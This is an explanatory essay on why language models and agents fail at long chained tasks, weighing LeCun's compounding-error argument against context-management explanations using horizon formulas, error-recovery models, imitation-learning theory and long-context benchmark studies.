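# Error accumulation in long chained tasks: a limit of learned models or a context-management problem?

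## The question and the terms it needs

Error accumulation occurs when a system fails at a long task because of mistakes in steps it can do almost perfectly one at a time. In language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, it appears even in a task as simple as keeping a running total. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of 100 common English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the result. All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time, but they made mistakes on later turns. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its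 runs.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to perfect over long runs when models only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. It fell once the models also had to carry the total from turn to turn. One explanation is that a model that picks its outputs by probability will always make a mistake eventually, so it cannot complete long chains of dependent steps. Another is that the model has a worse context by the fifteenth turn than it had at the first, because the context is longer and may contain a wrong total. In that case, ordinary software could fix the failure by giving the model a better context.

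### Tokens, contexts and agents

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and nearly every other token gets a probability close to zero. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the same function on the longer sequence. A thousand-word answer takes at least a thousand of these rounds. Engineers call models that work this way autoregressive.

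*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a reply to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, stresses that no hidden state carries over between rounds. The function has to recompute any plan or concept from the text for each new token. In the running-total task, the model therefore has no private record of the sum. It has only the numbers it wrote in earlier turns and the list of words so far, so if it wrote a wrong total at turn nine, it finds that wrong total at turn ten.

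The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own earlier words. The context window is the most text it can read at once. An assistant that works for hours on a large program produces more text than its window holds, so some of it must be left out. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that a bigger window would not solve the problem. It reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, even when everything still fits.

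By itself, a model only produces text. It acts through a harness, the ordinary software that builds its context, runs its tools and determines when to call it again. If the task is to fix a fault in a program, the harness first sends the model a description of the fault. The model writes a command to open a file, and the harness runs the command, adds the file's text to the context and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model reports that the work is finished or the harness stops it. The model and harness together make an agent, which Anthropic defines as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

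Usage of "agent" varies a little. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the word only for the part that chooses the next action and count the harness separately. They separate the two because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. They see determining how much each part contributes as one of the main unsolved measurement problems in the field.

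A step is one action or inference in a chain, whose result later steps depend on. The per-step error rate is the probability that a step goes wrong when the state before it is correct. Researchers define steps of very different sizes, which makes their numbers hard to compare. An error rate of one in a thousand is very poor if a step is a single token but fairly good if it is an hour of programming. LeCun counts each token as a step, while Sinha and colleagues count one lookup and one addition together. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) counts each move of a disk in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player shifts a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

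Horizon length is the length of the longest task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers measure it in steps or in the time a skilled person would need to do the task. On the running-total task, Qwen3-32B had a 50% horizon length of less than 15 steps.

A long task can fit in a short context, though people often confuse the two kinds of length. Chen and colleagues treat the number of steps as a property of the task, and the number of tokens a model can attend to as an independent property of the model. They also consider whether information persists from one step or session to the next, which is a property of the whole system. For example, a harness could have a model add up a million numbers while showing it only the current total and the next number at each step.

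### Telling a context problem from a limit of the model

A failure is a context-management problem if it disappears when every step receives a short, correct and sufficient context. It is a limit of the model if it persists even then, and a fundamental limit if neither scale nor training reduces it.

In the running-total task, a short context holds only the instruction, the current total and the next number, and leaves out the two hundred earlier turns. A correct context gives the true total, even if the model's last answer was wrong. A sufficient context includes everything the step needs. A note that the total "is now fairly large" would be short and correct but not sufficient, because the step needs the exact total.

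Sinha and colleagues came close to meeting these conditions in a trial that asked only for the sum of two given numbers, and accuracy was nearly perfect. Most of the failure on the running total therefore counts as a context-management problem. The model they tested also kept the total correct for longer when they cut the context down to the most recent turns. The rare sums that a model gets wrong even when given only the two numbers are a limit of the model. That limit would be fundamental only if larger or better trained models made such errors just as often.

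This way of sorting failures has two difficulties. First, the test can identify a failure's cause without providing a fix. In the experiment, somebody knew the correct total and could supply it, but in most work worth automating nobody does. The system has to write its own short context, and it can get that wrong too. Meyerson and colleagues give each call to the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The call returns a new move and the new position, which goes into the next call. The model still writes the state at every step, which is one reason they have several calls vote on it. Second, a critic could fairly object that carrying the total was the whole task, and that a harness which carries it has taken over part of the job.

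The other difficulty is that a sufficient context may be long. Someone who changes a large program may need to know about a decision from weeks ago whose importance nobody saw at the time. Anthropic's engineers warn that aggressive summarizing loses this kind of detail. If a task needs most of its history at every step, no context can meet all the conditions, and the test is inconclusive. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into small enough pieces. If such problems exist, a loss of accuracy on long contexts would be a real obstacle to solving them, whatever its cause.

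### Three claims under one word

People who say that language models face a limit on long tasks may be making different claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The weakest claim, which could be called the asymptotic claim, is that any nonzero rate of fatal errors makes a long enough task almost certain to fail. A fatal error is one that is never repaired and makes the whole task fail. If every step carries the same independent chance *e* of such an error, the chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a Stanford-hosted post, accepts this algebra but asks whether errors in real systems are independent and beyond repair. If systems catch and undo many of their mistakes, the formula does not describe them.

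The ceiling claim is stronger. It holds that no model in a whole class can get past some fixed task length, however large it is or however well it is trained. The formula does not imply this, because for any length, some error rate is low enough to give 99% reliability. A ceiling requires the extra premise that models in the class cannot go below some minimum error rate, and that premise needs its own argument from how such models compute.

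The practical claim is that failure comes at a task length too short to be useful. Whether this is true depends on which tasks people want done and how much failure they can tolerate. Drafts that go wrong half the time may still be worth having if a reader can spot the bad ones in a minute, but that failure rate would be unacceptable for a hospital's drug orders.

The asymptotic claim can be true while the practical claim is false. Imagine a system that makes a fatal error on average once in a billion steps. It fails about one in a thousand tasks of a million steps. Its chance of success falls to one half only after about 693 million steps, or about 22 years at one step per second. It would still almost certainly fail on a long enough task, such as the Tower of Hanoi with 64 disks, which takes more than 18 quintillion moves. But at one move per second that puzzle would take about 585 billion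 years, so the failure would not matter in practice.

Meyerson and colleagues point out that ordinary digital equipment also loses or flips single bits all the time, and that error correction lets people treat computation and communication as if they were exact.

No one has shown a language model with an error rate of one in a billion, so the example establishes only a logical point. Meyerson and colleagues measured rates nearer one in a thousand on single moves, for small models with short answers. A system with that rate of fatal errors and no means of repair has an even chance of failing within about 700 steps, which is too short for many purposes. The practical claim would then be true of that system, but this would not show whether there is a ceiling, since the next model might go ten times as far.

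### Who leans which way

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2024) argues that errors compound with every token and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated this view in September 2025. His formula by itself supports only the asymptotic claim, which is much weaker than his wording.

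Sinha and colleagues present their results as observations about current models and "not inherent properties of transformers", the design used by nearly all current language models. Meyerson and colleagues think that a persistent error rate fundamentally limits a single model but need not limit a system built from many small calls. Their evidence is a run of over a million Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake. Practitioners of context engineering, the craft of choosing what a model reads at each step, mostly attribute errors to the context. *The New Skill in AI is Not Prompting, It's Context Engineering* gives the bluntest version of this view, that most agent failures are now caused by the context rather than the model. This claim is a judgement from practice and should carry less weight than a controlled experiment.

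LeCun is describing a model left to run on its own output, and Meyerson and colleagues agree that such a model will fail. They disagree with him about whether a harness around the same model counts as a major redesign. He wants a different kind of model, while they keep the model and change how software calls it.

Training may cause errors that people blame on the architecture or the context. Anthropic's engineers give two reasons why models lose accuracy on long contexts. The first is architectural. Every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, which strains the model's capacity to track them. The second is that short sequences are more common than long ones in the training data, so models are trained less on connections across a long text. Sinha and colleagues suspect that training also explains why mistakes lead to more mistakes, since a model trained to continue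 a text in the most likely way may learn to continue a text full of errors with more errors. They found no such effect in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful results, to reason in writing before answering.

The operational distinction sorts failures by what removes them, but a single failure can have more than one remedy. If a model fails because it has had too little practice at long tasks, the failure would disappear when a harness shortens the context, so it would be classified as a context-management problem. It might equally disappear if developers trained the model on longer tasks and left the context as it was. Fixing a failure by shortening the context therefore does not show that the model could never have learned to handle the long one.

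## How small errors multiply over many steps

One of LeCun's slides shows a tree of every sequence of tokens that a model could write, with a small region that holds the correct answers. His formula for the chance that a sequence of *n* tokens stays in that region, (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, assumes that each token has the same independent chance *e* of leaving it for good. He used the same argument to explain why models make things up in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He called the independence of the errors "a very strong assumption" but still held that the drift towards nonsense is exponential.

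### The horizon formula

Let *p* = 1 − *e* be the accuracy of a single step. A task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*H*</sup>. To find the longest task that succeeds with probability *s*, set *p*<sup>*H*</sup> = *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and therefore

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

For small error rates ln(*p*) is very close to −*e*, so the 50% horizon is about 0.693 divided by the error rate.

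| Step accuracy *p* | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | 99% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Requiring high reliability greatly shortens the tasks a system can complete. A system with a 50% chance of finishing a 693-step task can finish only about 10 steps with 99% reliability.

Pessimists and optimists both use this formula. A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* complains that halving the error rate would be a great achievement but would only double the length of a coherent text. Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same algebra. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds less than one point to a model's score on a single-step test, but it makes the 50% horizon ten times longer.

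The same point applies to horizons that keep doubling, as METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had reported for software work. A model's 50% horizon is the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success. A horizon of one step needs 50% accuracy per step, two steps need 71%, four need 84% and eight need 92%. Doubling the horizon from 1,024 steps to 2,048 raises the required accuracy only from 99.93% to 99.97%, which would look like no progress on a short test.

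The disagreement is about how hard it is to keep cutting the error rate, which the formula doesn't cover. Sinha and colleagues offer a little evidence. On the running-total task, larger models had much longer horizons than smaller ones from the same family, with no sign that the benefit was shrinking. But Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes from each family, so they chose not to fit a law to the trend.

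### Constant rates and independent errors

If the error rate changes from step to step, the chance of a flawless run is the product of the per-step accuracies. For small error rates, this is close to exp(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the error rates so far. If the rate is constant, *S* grows in proportion to *n*, which gives LeCun's exponential. If the rate rises during the task, the chance of success falls faster than that. Sinha and colleagues measured such a rise in the running-total task.

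An error rate that falls as the run goes on can greatly improve the chance of finishing without a mistake. If the error rate at each step is 0.1 divided by the step's number, a run has a 47% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake and a 24% chance of completing a million. A constant rate that gave the same 47% chance at 1,000 steps would leave practically no chance at a million.

Error rates also differ between tasks. If half the tasks in a set have an error rate of 0.1% per step and half have 1.9%, the average is 1%. At that average rate, LeCun's formula predicts that fewer than 1% of runs will complete 500 steps without an error. The true figure is 30%, and nearly all of those runs come from the easier half. Success over a mixed set of tasks can therefore fall slowly even if each task follows the formula exactly.

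Independence matters less to LeCun's formula than his caution suggests. The probability that every step is right equals the probability that the first is right, times the probability that the second is right given that the first was, and so on to the end. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. The formula requires only that these conditional probabilities are all the same.

If the error rate is an average over whole runs, the formula underestimates success when errors cluster in a few runs, because clustered errors spoil fewer runs than the same number of scattered ones. Suppose a model gets every step wrong in 1% of its runs and no step wrong in the other 99%. Its average error rate is 1% per step, so the formula gives it a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, but it actually completes 99% of tasks of any length.

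Self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after reading its earlier ones, produces error clusters of this sort. It cannot make the first mistake happen sooner, because the context contains no mistakes before then. The harm comes in tasks that can tolerate a few errors, where it makes the model less likely to recover.

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, presents a theory in which the rate at which reliability degrades during generation depends on how the output's tokens are correlated with one another. Majumdar also argues that every generative task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much of the uncertainty about the output the context can resolve. More context would close part of the gap between this ceiling and perfect reliability, and the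 rest comes from ambiguity in the task. On this account, some of the error LeCun counts in *e* comes from missing context.

### Recovery from errors

LeCun's argument depends most heavily on the assumption that the model never repairs an error. In the interview, Fridman asked him whether the large amount of truth in the training data might pull a model back towards correct answers. LeCun replied that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that training can cover only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. His reply gives a reason to expect errors on unusual prompts, but does not show that a model cannot notice and correct its own errors.

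Another commenter on the *Contra LeCun* post makes this objection, arguing that a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one, so its chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute the remark to the writer Gwern and use it in *Beyond Exponential Decay*.

Whether such corrections refute LeCun depends on which texts belong in his region of correct answers. If the region includes texts that make an error and then correct it, a model that does this never leaves the region, so *e* covers only errors that can't be repaired, and the formula holds with a smaller *e*. If the region includes only texts with no errors, the formula overstates how often the final answer is wrong.

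In a simple model of error and recovery, a system is either on track or off track. At each step, it goes off track with probability *e* if it is on, and gets back on with probability *r* if it is off. In the long run, it leaves the track as often as it returns, so if it spends a share *q* of its time on track, then *qe* = (1 − *q*)*r*, which gives *q* = *r*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.2, an error lasts five steps on average and the system is on track 95% of the time, whether it has run for 100 steps or a million. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 100 steps is 37%.

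The 95% is the chance that the system is on track when the task ends. That is the right measure for a computer program, which doesn't have to work until it is finished. For a series of payments that all have to be right the first time, recovery comes too late, so the chance of success is still 37%. Recovery must also be frequent compared with error. If *r* were 0.001 instead of 0.2, the system would be on track only 9% of the time.

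A model needs some way to detect that it is off track. Chen and colleagues conclude from the literature that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning unless the correction is grounded in something outside the model. Brando Miranda's post, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests using a strict verifier such as the checker in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. When the checker rejects a step, the system can go back and sample another one.

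### Fatal errors

Few real systems can undo everything. Suppose that a fraction *f* of errors is fatal and that the system recovers quickly from the rest. Each step then has a probability of about *fe* of ending the task, so the chance of surviving *n* steps is roughly (1 − *fe*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This is LeCun's exponential again with a smaller rate. For *e* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.05, the half-life, which is the length at which half of all runs have failed, rises from 69 steps to about 1,386. (The calculation ignores the short periods off track.)

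Halving the fraction of errors that are fatal lengthens the half-life exactly as much as halving the error rate. A harness that catches and repairs 19 errors out of 20 therefore lengthens it as much as a new model that makes one-twentieth as many. With either change, the chance of success still falls toward zero as the task gets longer. It levels off above zero only if fatal errors disappear completely, or become rare so quickly as the work goes on that their summed probability stays finite.

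LeCun's more recent statements fit this picture. In a 2026 interview, covered in the Taiwanese news report *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* (鉅亨網), he argues that users can ask a language model to try again after a wrong answer, but a robot often cannot take back a wrong movement. He mentions coding agents that deleted disks by mistake. He also calls programming the field where language models are most reliable, because people can at least check code afterwards. He still thinks that such models cannot become reliable, and he regards tools and reflection loops as external additions that leave the model itself unchanged. His opponents could accept that description and reply that these additions reduce *f*.

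Miranda proposes to settle the matter by measuring how often a model with a verifier succeeds at outputs of different lengths, then testing whether LeCun's curve or the two-state model with recovery fits the results better. A third candidate, with the same success rate at every length, serves as a baseline. The May 2026 post gives no results, and Miranda does not seem to have published any since.

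Success rates alone would not be enough for the test. A system with *e* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.05 produces almost the same curve over long tasks as a system that makes one error per 2,000 steps and never recovers. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also flatten the curve without any recovery. Separating these cases requires counting errors and repairs within each run, which is possible with a verifier like Lean's because it checks every step.

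### Whether errors fall on a few decisive tokens

Arbuzov and colleagues also reject the formula for another reason. They think that most tokens hardly affect whether a long text is right, because grammar and the surrounding words make them nearly certain. A small number of key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, carry most of the risk. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, the chance of a correct output is about

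(1 − *e*<sub>key</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *e*<sub>non</sub>)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>,

where *e*<sub>key</sub> and *e*<sub>non</sub> are the error rates on key tokens and on all the others. They expect *e*<sub>non</sub> to approach zero as the context fills up, which leaves only the first factor. Everything then depends on how fast *k* grows. If it grows like the logarithm of *n*, success falls as a power of *n*. If it grows like the square root, success falls faster than that but still more slowly than an exponential in *n*. If *k* stops growing at some point, longer outputs are no less reliable than shorter ones.

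Their main evidence for key tokens is a measurement by Fang and colleagues, who compared how well a model predicts each token from a long context and from a short one. About 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on the distant context. How well a model predicted those tokens had an absolute correlation of about 0.96 with its performance on other tasks. How well it predicted the remaining 91% had almost no relation to that performance.

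This shows which tokens depend on distant text, but not that errors occur on them. It also doesn't support the idea that *k* grows slowly. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, *k* grows in proportion to *n* and the decay is still exponential. With an error rate of 1% on key tokens, the half-life would be 766 tokens instead of 69. Arbuzov and colleagues at one point describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable", but their slow decay requires that share to shrink as texts get longer.

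They also cite majority voting, which samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. It raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. Contrary to their claim, a uniform error rate would not rule out such gains. If 37% of runs are flawless, those runs all reach the same correct answer, while the other 63% may give many different wrong answers, so the correct answer can win the vote without a majority.

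Arbuzov and colleagues admit that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on a single benchmark, and that they argue for their decay curves from supporting evidence. The theory also fits tasks poorly when every step matters. In the running total, one wrong number makes the sum wrong, so *k* equals *n*. The theory is more convincing as an argument against counting each token as a step. If a 2,000-token essay rests on 20 decisions, then 20 is the better value for *n*, and LeCun's choice of unit makes failure look much more likely than it is.

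No other theory has replaced the simple formula either. Chen and colleagues found that only 10 of the first 1,419 papers they collected were about the theory and oversight of long-running agents. They leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

### What imitation learning adds

Robotics researchers ran into a similar problem years before current language models existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. The first stage of training a language model is much like this, with human text as the recordings and the next token as the action.

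Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved earlier. Suppose a learner trained on recordings of an expert picks the wrong action with probability *e* in the situations the expert encounters. Over *n* steps, it may make as many as *n*<sup>2</sup>*e* mistakes on average. It has *n* chances to make its first mistake, each with probability *e*, and that mistake can put it in a situation the recordings don't cover. It may then get all the remaining steps wrong, which can be almost *n* steps.

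An example by Kääriäinen, which they cite, shows that quadratic growth can occur. His formula for the expected number of mistakes matches that of the two-state model when *r* = *e*, where getting back on track is as rare as leaving it. With *e* = 0.001, the learner makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and about 284 in 1,000, so it makes about sixty times as many mistakes on a task ten times as long.

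The growth becomes linear under a different kind of training. If *e* is the error rate in the situations the learner itself creates, the extra cost of its mistakes over *n* steps is at most *u* × *n* × *e*, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. *u* is a small constant if the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as *n* if a mistake ruins the rest of the task, and the quadratic growth then returns.

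To train a learner this way, Ross and colleagues let it act, record the situations it gets into, ask the expert for the right action in each, and retrain it on all the data so far. They call the method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

One commenter on the *Contra LeCun* post doubts that anything similar could work for language models, because it would take a collection, many times larger than the internet, of their mistakes with human corrections. The same exchange includes an information-theoretic argument that errors accumulate. If a model's probabilities differ at all from those behind human text, then as its text gets longer, the probability of a human writing it falls exponentially relative to that of a typical human text of the same length. The model's input would become increasingly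 unlike its training data.

The post's author replies that the probabilities of long sequences nearly always separate exponentially, and that what matters is whether each continuation makes sense. The derivation also assumes that the model's output is at least as varied as human text. Software that always picks the most likely token can produce text that is more probable than typical human writing, and the ratio then moves in the opposite direction.

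Developers no longer train models only on human text. In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates its own attempts at a task, a program evaluates each outcome, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. The model thus learns from situations that its own outputs created, including those that follow a mistake. This only partly meets the condition for the linear bound, because DAgger's expert gives the right action for every situation, whereas here a single reward covers the whole attempt.

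More recent theory has also weakened the case against plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study learners trained on log loss, which penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. Language models are trained on the same loss. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses one set of parameters for every step, the learner's shortfall in reward grows only linearly with task length when each step has its own reward. It does not grow with length when the total reward has a fixed maximum. If the reward is 1 for matching the expert throughout and 0 otherwise, the chance of any departure therefore has a bound that does not depend on task length.

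This is consistent with LeCun's algebra, because he treats the per-step error rate *e* as fixed, whereas in the analysis by Foster and colleagues it can fall as the task gets longer. Their learner trains on a given number of complete demonstrations, each as long as the task, and longer demonstrations contain more information. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert stayed the same or improved slightly as they lengthened the task. Small tests on text generation gave a similar but less clear result.

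The conditions are hard to meet for language. The learner must be able in principle to represent the expert exactly. Human writers also continue the same text in different ways, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth in error can be unavoidable with such variable experts when every step earns a reward, unless the task allows recovery from mistakes. The learner also needs full-length demonstrations, but the training text contains few long sequences.

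## How accuracy falls as the context grows

The shortage of long training texts also affects how well a model reads. Many models do worse on a small problem when it follows thousands of words of unrelated text than when it appears alone. In a chained task, the context usually grows with every step, so a model may do its five-hundredth step under worse conditions than its first.

### Why the same step gets harder

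When a transformer processes a token, it draws on earlier tokens through a calculation called attention. It scores each earlier token for relevance, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum, so that the resulting weights add up to one. Suppose that one token holds the number a step needs, and that its score is higher by *a* than the scores of *n* irrelevant tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is then

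exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + *n*).

If this token gets half the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, it gets only 0.1% among a million. To keep its half, *a* would have to rise from about 6.9 to 13.8. This dilution is a property of the architecture, because the weights have to add up to one at any length. It doesn't set a maximum length, however. The required advantage grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and training can teach a model to produce larger ones. (Real models run many such calculations side by side, and irrelevant tokens never score exactly alike.)

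Text that resembles what the step needs reduces accuracy more than plainly irrelevant text does. After 200 turns of the running-total task, the context contains about 200 outdated totals, and each looks much like the current one. Their scores are close to the right token's score, so *a* is small in the cases where a large value matters most. The contents of the context cause this problem, and a harness can fix it by deleting the old totals.

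Anthropic's engineers also blame a lack of practice on long sequences, which is a property of the training data. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) calls the result "shallow long-context adaptation" and uses it to explain sudden drops in accuracy in Qwen models. The experiments used texts at their natural lengths, without padding or cutting them. That avoids artificial inputs, but questions about long texts may be harder than questions about short ones, so the design can't isolate the effect of length.

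### Experiments that change only the length

Two older works, both from 2024, shaped this research. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues) found that models have the most trouble using information in the middle of a long context. RULER, a set of tests by Hsieh and colleagues, added tasks such as tracing and combining scattered facts to measure how much of its context window a model can actually use.

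Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened the context while keeping the problem the same. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and filled the gap with Paul Graham essays. To check whether the model could find the information, they asked it in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with a 128,000-token window, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens. Its accuracy on these problems was still 24.2 points lower than without the filler.

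Replacing the essays with blank spaces generally reduced the losses but did not remove them. Du and colleagues then masked the filler, blocking the model from attending to it. The model now processed the same words as in the short version, but with a gap of up to 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question. Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on adding three variables from a list of 50, and from 57% to 7% on a set of programming problems. Mistral-7B, another small open model, lost between 8 and 34 points at this length, depending on the task.

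Dilution can't explain the losses with masking, because the masked tokens received no attention, so the remaining difference is distance. Du and colleagues connect their result to earlier work that attributes such losses to a positional bias that models acquire in training.

Accuracy also fell, by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, when the blank spaces came before the evidence and left it next to the question. Distance therefore isn't the whole explanation either. The models could attend to the blanks here, so dilution may be responsible. Masking filler placed before the evidence would remove both causes, but Du and colleagues report no such trial. Llama and Mistral encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, so their calculations would then be almost the same as for the short prompt, and most of the loss should disappear. "Length alone" in the title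 is best read as shorthand for distance and dilution together.

The effect varies greatly between models with the same basic design. With blank filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the three variables perfectly at every length up to 30,000 tokens, and Gemini did better on school mathematics with filler than without it. A Claude model lost 68 points on the multiple-choice problems, while GPT-4o lost one. Du and colleagues don't explain this gap, which is so large that something besides length, such as refusals or badly formatted answers, may have contributed. Such differences suggest that training strongly influences how much accuracy a model loses.

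Accuracy lost to filler meets the test for a context-management problem. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, shows that the content of the extra text affects accuracy. In one experiment, models had to find the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, which was given in a single sentence within a long collection of essays or research papers. The researchers added up to four near misses, including advice from a college professor and advice that the narrator had once thought the best, "but not anymore". One near miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with context length. The position of the answer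 made no notable difference, unlike in *Lost in the Middle*. All the models did better when the filler's sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays, a difference that length alone cannot explain.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about past conversations. Each model received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 said the full history contained no dates for a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, although the dates were there. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant text for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It has published the code for its experiments and does not claim to know why the models did worse with the full history.

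Longer contexts also affect models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five such models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
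|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

On a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed at 89.6%.

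The models did not seem confused by the plays. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues inspected, the model briefly mentioned the extract, dismissed it as irrelevant and went on with the problem. It reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner than usual, but then did much less checking. To test whether the filler caused this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again with different amounts of filler in front. The model ended its reasoning there in 21% of cases with no filler, 26% with 128 tokens of filler and 46% with 16,000. The word "wait", which often introduces a second check, became about half as common. The reasoning up to that point was the same each time, so the filler must have caused the difference.

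In the two-state model of error and recovery, a long context can therefore lower *r* as well as raise *e*, because the model catches fewer of its mistakes. The effect starts far below the window's limit, and a few hundred tokens of filler shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on an easier set of problems. But the loss of accuracy may be smaller than the table suggests for long chains of simple steps, because Rodionov and colleagues found most of the loss on medium and hard problems when they grouped problems by difficulty for two of the models.

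### Windows of a million tokens

A model's advertised context length is the size of its window. Its effective length is the longest input it can process before its score on a given task drops below a chosen level, so it varies by task.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the longest advertised context windows have grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. According to the AI Central newsletter article *The million token models*, five leading models reached a million tokens in one quarter of early 2026. Meta claims a window of ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, but the same article cites independent tests in which the model's recall got worse beyond one million.

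*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest measurement of effective length in 2026, tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Every model's average score was lower over all eight lengths than over the lengths up to 128,000. The mean loss was 24.3%, ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7. Tests whose length never changes carry a third of the weight, so these figures understate the decline on the other tests.

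The decline also depends on the task. In one test, MRCR, the model has to find a particular request among several nearly identical ones in a long conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 85 on this test up to 128,000 tokens but 50 over the full range. On a test of learning from labelled examples in the context, the same model averaged 98 over the full range. Scores for understanding code fell little for most models.

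Accuracy fell by less than 25% overall for eleven of the fifteen models that reasoned in writing, and by about 20% to 60% for the models that did not. Huang and colleagues treat this as a correlation, because the two groups also differ in their training.

*ATLAS* varies more than context length. In its graph-search task, a longer context contains a larger graph, which is harder to search. When a text was too long for a model's window, the researchers cut out the middle, so the model may have failed because the information was missing. GLM-4.7's score fell from 30 at 128,000 tokens to 7 at 256,000, and Huang and colleagues warn that such sharp drops combine real weakness with the effect of texts that exceed the window.

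Accuracy also often falls at lengths well within current context windows. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents. The median drop in accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 points, though one model had no drop. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents never mention.

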